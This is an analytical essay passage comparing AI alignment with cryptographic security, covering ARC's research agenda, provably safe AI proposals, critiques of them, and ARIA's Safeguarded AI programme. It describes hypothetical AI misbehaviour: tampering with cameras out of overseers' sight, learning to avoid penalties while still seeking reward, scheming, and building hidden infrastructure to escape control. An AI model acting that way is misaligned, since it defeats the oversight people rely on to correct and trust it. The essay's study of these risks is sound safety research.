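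Iterated amplification is meant to fix this by giving the raters AI assistants, which divide hard questions into easier ones and point out consequences that people would miss. But suppose the AI has learned, from an enormous number of videos, to predict events off screen, such as what code a computer is running. This learning took far more computation than the assistants can redo, and they can't divide it into pieces small enough to check. Developers who ignore these predictions will do worse than a competitor who uses them, but if they use them, the AI may again find a plan that tampers with the cameras out of sight.

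Imitative generalization searches only for models of the world that people can understand, perhaps with help, and picks one that predicts the data well. In Christiano's counterexample, an AI simulates the world atom by atom and reads the video data off the simulation. Adding facts about people or cameras would make the model longer without improving its predictions, so the search would leave them out. He found this scenario inconsistent because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But the counterexample still worked with a less detailed model that was merely alien, and he went back to looking for a better algorithm.

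Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. His optimism came partly from a comparison with ordinary software. A programmer should be able to write an unzipping program that never sends the user's keystrokes to a stranger, whatever turns out to be true about data compression.

He did not "expect to literally have a proof-of-safety". At best, he expected some convincing arguments, followed by years of failed attempts to find a failure story. Cryptographers trust their hardness assumptions on similar evidence. Their evidence is stronger because anyone can check a claimed factorisation by multiplying, whereas two careful people can disagree about whether a failure story is plausible.

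Christiano's rule is less exact than a security definition, which sets precise limits on an attacker. The rule covers "plausible" worlds, meaning what a network might learn and what might then happen, but he never defines "plausible". When other researchers pressed him, he replied that the line between plausible and implausible need not be firm, and agreed that applying the method takes discretion. One of them, Rohin Shah, liked the approach but doubted that he could use it himself. Nobody can write a reduction without a fixed definition, because there is no exact statement to prove.

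Christiano answers that cryptography started out the same way. On his account, early cryptographers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually turned them into definitions such as semantic security. Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, likewise began with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning". The precedent is partly fair, and Goldwasser and Micali's handkerchief is one such story, but they were working with messages and keys, which were already mathematical objects. Christiano concedes that a theorist can completely specify a graph but not a story about the world, though he thinks this is usually a difference of degree.

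In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used cryptography library, asked Christiano why the comparison with cryptography didn't make him far more pessimistic. Christiano replied that people with some theoretical training can usually see which attacks a security proof leaves out, and that practitioners don't prioritize them. The history of TLS mostly supports his view, since cryptographers knew that padding errors and timing could leak information before they published the proofs that left them out. HAWK supports it less, because its expert reviewers missed the attack.

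### ARC's search for something weaker than proof

ARC has since concentrated on explaining why a neural network behaves as it does, so that people can predict its behavior in new situations. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) explains why it gave up on proofs about large networks. Other researchers had proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small network. Checking every input gave the best bound but required an extremely long proof, and shorter proofs gave looser bounds. A proof must allow for the worst possible interaction between parts of the network, even if those parts hardly interact.

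ARC proposes "heuristic explanations" instead. In these, researchers assume there is no hidden structure and revise their conclusion if someone points some out. For example, treating the digits of π as random gives a best guess that one in ten is a zero.

ARC measures how good an explanation is by how much surprise it removes, counted in bits. One of its examples is a circuit with eight on-off inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, the outputs carry 256 bits of surprise, one for each combination. It takes 1 bit to state that the last gate is an OR gate. Since an OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, the remaining surprise falls to about 106 bits. It takes 23 bits in all to state that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, and this leaves no surprise, because "A or not A" is always true. This second explanation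 amounts to a proof. The OR-gate explanation does not, but it is still useful.

Assuming by default that there is no hidden structure resembles the random oracle model, and ARC would treat the output of a cryptographic hash function as random. This assumption has a similar weakness, because a network could contain structure that defeats it, as the specially built programs did in the 2025 attack on Fiat–Shamir proofs.

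The danger of wrongly assuming independence is clearest for rare disasters, whose probability ARC most wants to estimate. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, finding their combined probability by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ trials. Someone who knew the detector's structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million trials in total, and multiply the results. But if the conditions always occurred together, the true risk would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

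ARC now organises its work around a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Roughly, for any kind of network there should be a method that estimates average behaviour from the network's structure at least as accurately as random testing does in the same computing time. The method may use an explanation about as long as the network's list of parameters, even one that no human can read, but it must never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC calls such methods "mechanistic" but has not yet formally defined the word.

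In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem for one simple case, basic networks with random weights. Their method starts from the statistics of the inputs, such as their averages and correlations, and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any inputs through the network. For a network of fixed depth with n neurons in each layer, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. They proved that their method needs time proportional to only n/ε² when ε is small enough. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, it outperformed sampling across a ten-million-fold range in the amount of computation used, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

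Unlike a security proof, this theorem does not depend on a hardness assumption. But it concerns the average error over random networks, and for now only those with a mathematically convenient kind of neuron, so it guarantees nothing about any particular trained network. Training adds structure, and the method would need information about that structure.

Cryptography suggests that finding this structure may be impossible in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way to scramble a program so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equally long programs with the same behaviour it came from. If somebody scrambled a network's weights this way, finding the structure from the finished weights could be infeasible. ARC's answer is to record structure as it forms during training. According to a 2026 overview by one of ARC's researchers,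 ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into better estimates. ARC has also spent little time recently on what an AI should be aligned to, so it lacks a safety specification.

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a former ARC researcher wrote that he could not see how an explanation would reliably capture an AI's scheming without wasting effort on countless other details that don't affect its performance. In 2026, someone who had returned to ARC replied that the answers had become clearer and bolder, though not necessarily more comforting.

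Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He is confident that network behaviour has good explanations, but thinks there is a less than even chance that finding them is practical. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6–12 months.

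### Is a trained AI like an attacker?

Some alignment researchers think security is the wrong model. Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, rejects the idea that intuitions from computer security predict which alignment research will be difficult or valuable. He argues that most fields are unlike computer security, and that people don't raise children with a security mindset even though the results matter a great deal. A hacker studies a defence and looks for a way around it, but the mathematics of training involves no such adversary. Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary if one existed. He thinks developers have made enormous progress in avoiding one, mostly because large pretrained models can learn what people want from limited feedback.

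In Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue for MIRI, the security professional says that what matters "isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part". Rare inputs become dangerous when something selects for them, whether or not it is hostile. Training selects for networks that score well, so it can favour one that scores well for reasons its designers never considered. Yudkowsky also thinks the aim is to avoid creating an adversary. He thinks no defence could be relied on against a superintelligence, so the main safeguard has to be an AI that doesn't want to cause harm.

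The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often training on a reasonable-looking objective produces an AI that works against its developers. Experience with ciphers can't settle this, because ciphers aren't trained. Evidence from AI systems gives Pope's critics some support. Christiano writes that a model penalised for bad behaviour may learn to avoid the penalty while still seeking reward, and that the last few years have made this look more likely. Yet he estimates only a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. That is far below the near-certain failure that cryptographers expect of an amateur's cipher, though still far too high to treat training an AI like raising a child.

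## Proposals for AI with mathematical safety guarantees, and their critics

If people could check a proof that an AI's actions were safe, it would matter much less whether training had made the AI hostile to them. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building powerful AI, and the machines it can reach, on this principle. An AI would write each program with a proof that the program meets a specification. People would keep control of the specification and the software that checks the proof.

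The plan relies on the fact that proofs can be hard to find but easy to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a 300-line Python program can check any proof in standard mathematics that is written in full formal detail. An untrustworthy AI can therefore search for the proofs, because the checker rejects invalid ones regardless of who wrote them.

### Code that carries its own proof

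George Necula proposed "proof-carrying code" in the 1990s for modest purposes, such as showing that a program never confuses one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to the most capable AI systems and to build hardware that runs only code with such proofs. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it by drone. The design software, the computer chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating, so the plot could fail at any stage.

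They don't expect the finished AI systems to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. A network would learn a method, and other tools would then translate it into ordinary code. In a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy example. An automated tool analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program that did the same. His team then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. But most of what people ask of a language model lacks an obvious specification like the one for addition.

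Tegmark and Omohundro explicitly model their approach to hardware on theoretical cryptography. They want precise descriptions of each device, of what an adversary can do and of which outcomes are unacceptable. Cryptographers would call the first a description of the system and the other two its security definition. But Tegmark and Omohundro also want proof that a device detects every physically possible attempt to tamper with it, whereas Koblitz and Menezes doubt that any definition can cover even side channels.

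The plan also depends on hardness assumptions, because the hardware would check digital signatures before acting. If someone learned to forge these signatures, even a chip that met its specification would accept forged permissions. Omohundro later acknowledged in an online discussion that public-key cryptography rests on "much dicier assumptions" than some other parts of cryptography. He suggested adding such assumptions to the axioms and using as few as possible.

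### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing short of proof will do. Their argument has four steps:

1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of some axioms (every structure that satisfies them) has a proof from those axioms.
2. If a safety property has no proof, it is therefore false in at least one model.
3. Computers have only finitely many states, so there must be a real way to violate the property.
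4. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find it, and a malicious one would use it.

The third step works if the axioms describe the machine completely. Gödel's theorem is then unnecessary, because a list of every state the machine can reach either contains an unsafe state or amounts to a proof of safety. (The list may be too long to write down, since a memory of 300 bits has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms.) But if the axioms for a lock leave out the strength of its bolt, the lock may fail in some model and still be safe in reality, in which case the proof is missing because the axioms lack information about the lock.

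The fourth step has a bigger gap. Suppose a cipher uses a 128-bit key. An attacker can always guess the key, so the claim that nobody can read a message without being given the key is false. The claim therefore has no proof, and a violation exists. But a machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all, and a more intelligent attacker faces the same problem unless there is a method much better than guessing. Cryptographers rely on attacks needing too much computation to be practical, and most of their systems would fail a test that required that no attack exist.

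Tegmark and Omohundro could ask instead for a proof that every attack takes too much computation to be practical, but they would have to assume this for ciphers with short keys, as cryptographers do. Their argument does support the narrower worry that an unproved system may contain a flaw that takes little computation to exploit, and that a stronger attacker may notice it first, as an AI did with HAWK.

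### World models, specifications and verifiers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) fits this plan into a broader framework. Its 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that testing is not enough, noting that users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. In 2025 cryptographers proved, under hardness assumptions, that for some AI models a filter much weaker than the model cannot catch every harmful prompt.

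In the framework, a guarantee comes from three components. The paper ranks ways of building each by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | What it does | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings | 0: no model, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
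| Safety specification | States mathematically which effects are acceptable | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for narrow properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Produces a checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: software that keeps generating inputs to make the AI fail | 10: a sound limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

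Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. At level 8, a search for failures can stop at any time and report how much it has left uncovered. At level 9, the verifier gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure, and at level 10, a formal proof sets this bound at zero. These guarantees are relative to the world model, so a level-10 proof about a bad model can still be worthless.

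For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked set of traffic and safety rules. The world model would cover the car's own parts, other road users, the weather and the passengers. Because the model will sometimes be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors in the car to check the model's assumptions during the drive and hand control to a simpler backup system when an assumption fails.

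Even a simple security specification can leave out many kinds of attack. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But a computer that meets this specification can still admit a thief who has valid credentials because he guessed the password, tricked its owner into revealing it or worked it out from response times, as in Yudkowsky's example. Depending on how the designers define "access", the specification may also not cover someone who removes the disk and reads it elsewhere. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware, and propose further specifications for the underlying chips and sensors.

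Specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next. Developers could instead forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. They could also use a measurable stand-in for harm, but an AI that optimises strongly may satisfy the stand-in while doing harm. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety require specifying what the AI should aim for, and that AI can help by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict.

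### How errors in the world model add up

Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the effect of an imperfect world model with a simple formula. Suppose a proof shows that an AI will behave safely for n steps according to the model, and that the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The AI will then behave safely in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

(The formula requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step, given that none has happened before.)

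A controller that acts ten times a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees about a 37% chance of safety over that time. If ε is one in a billion, the guaranteed chance is about 99.9% over the same period, but it falls to 73% after a year. The true chance may be higher, because many errors in a model do no harm.

The proof does not supply ε, so someone has to estimate it, and very small values are hard to confirm. To be 95% confident that ε is below one in a billion, a tester would need about three billion steps without an error under constant conditions, which would take this controller more than nine years. An AI that searches for plans that score well in the model may also favour the plans that the model gets wrong, so an error rate measured on ordinary behaviour could be far too low. Cryptographers also have to estimate how much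 computation the best attack needs, but their estimate concerns the difficulty of one mathematical problem that anyone can study.

### Dickson's criticism and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody can turn the relevant parts of the world into such a system. His main example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that its software would not fail because of certain internal bugs. They proved nothing about the landing, or about what would happen if a transistor broke. One analysis attributed about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

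Omohundro answered in the comments that physicists already know the fundamental laws that govern everyday conditions, and that engineers have reliable models and design rules grounded in them. He added that designers can build a system that is easy to verify instead of having to verify whatever they are given. They also don't always need to simulate the system. For example, conservation of energy is enough to prove that a weight on an ideal spring will never move beyond a certain distance.

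Another commenter raised the case of the Dali, a container ship that lost power in 2024 and brought down a bridge in Baltimore. It is hopeless to prove from basic physics that a ship will keep its power, and trivial to prove it from a circuit diagram, because the power sources in circuit diagrams never fail. Omohundro replied that proofs can't prevent physical failures but can limit their probability and the damage they do. He suggested tugboats, an anchor that drops automatically and maintenance records that nobody can falsify. These are sensible precautions, but a limit on the probability of a power cut depends on data about real generators. Such a limit is also much weaker than what Tegmark and Omohundro promised in 2023, that violations would be "provably physically impossible".

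Dickson's criticism is strongest in biology. He argues that to prove a new virus harmless, someone would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need to know the body's starting state, but a multi-year project at Google had mapped only about a millionth of a human brain. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection, comparing the task to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

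Omohundro and other readers replied that this is unnecessary, because a DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it will never make any pathogen on a fixed list. Dalrymple and colleagues give this example, and it looks feasible. But the proof wouldn't cover a pathogen that an AI has just invented, and Tegmark and Omohundro had written that design software would produce only what was provably safe for humans. Omohundro and the other readers were therefore defending a more modest proposal than the one Dickson attacked.

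Dickson is less fair to the 2024 framework. He treats its supporters as mostly promising a failure rate of zero, although Dalrymple and colleagues also accept bounds on the probability of harm. They also argue that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They are right that this makes the beliefs easier to criticise, but it doesn't make them more likely to be true, and a model of human society would contain far more of them than a cryptographic proof does.

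They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the AI's own model may be unreadable to humans, a difficulty that recurs in Christiano's failure stories.

A commenter who supports proof-carrying code distinguished proving that a program can't be hacked, which requires knowledge of that program, from proving that it will never harm anything else, which requires knowledge of everything it might affect, including undiscovered bugs in other people's servers. Most cryptographic proofs are of the first kind, because they protect one system against outsiders.

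Omohundro said he was focusing on protecting infrastructure from AI, which is also the first kind. Another commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own hidden infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that this problem was "potentially huge". His long-term plan requires every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the greatest danger in the years before that infrastructure exists.

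Dickson's last objection is that a buyer can't tell whether a proof describes the machine they bought, which may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Someone using a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect the machine at all. Omohundro's answer was a chain of trustworthy records covering each component from manufacture onwards. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, now directs a British research programme based on it. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), she treats the problem as unsolved. She writes that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system in question, and that existing work on zero-knowledge proofs and secure supply chains will need adapting.

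### Machine-written proofs and the ARIA programme

Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI would learn to write proofs, and it quickly did. In 2023 they cited a system from Meta that could prove 82.6% of the theorems in a standard collection. Three years later AI had proved that VP ≠ VNP, and the proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI both came with versions for Lean, software that checks every step.

AI is also getting better at writing verified software. People needed about 27 person-years to verify seL4, the 9,300-line core of an operating system. In a recent test with 12,504 specifications, general-purpose AI models wrote code and a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 27% of those in Lean.

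All of this is consistent with the view of Dickson, who expected AI to help prove theorems but saw little sign that it would soon help model the world. VP ≠ VNP is an exact mathematical statement, so its truth doesn't depend on any measurement. When an AI verifies software, people still have to decide what it should prove. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and wants better tools to help people audit them.

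Her programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder, which has backed it with £59 million. When it began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, it aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped that this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", which would check the AI's actions against a specification.

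In 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million track to develop specialised AI that could work in this way. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. ARIA moved the money to an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs.

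Ammann's May 2026 thesis adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient. ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for AI in physical systems and made cybersecurity its first application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, progress has disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

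Dickson's objection about modelling the world has less force in cybersecurity, because software is already a system of symbols. But the programme is also less ambitious now. It mainly tries to guarantee the software that AI writes or attacks, and guarantees about an AI's effects on the world are a more distant goal.

ARIA set aside £20 million for this work in a call for proposals, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2026). The call says that if developers specify a system's possible behaviours and prove that the code stays within them, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find". But it also offers £2–3 million for an independent team to attack the verified systems, because a specification may be incomplete, the assumed threats may omit real ones and the underlying components may fail. In each eight-week cycle, developers have six weeks to build and verify something, the attackers have one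 week to try to break it, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The attackers can watch the whole development process.

The bold claim covers only attacks that consist of sending data to a machine. ARIA excludes physical side channels, deception of staff, badly configured systems and compromised suppliers. It estimates that 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that don't depend on compromised suppliers or on phishing and other deception. Even complete success would therefore leave most of the damage for other defences to prevent.

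By late 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The proof checker protects these projects from false proofs, but it can't detect when an AI has helped users write a subtly wrong specification. Ammann accepts that what the programme can gain from AI still depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are. She leaves open whether the programme should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
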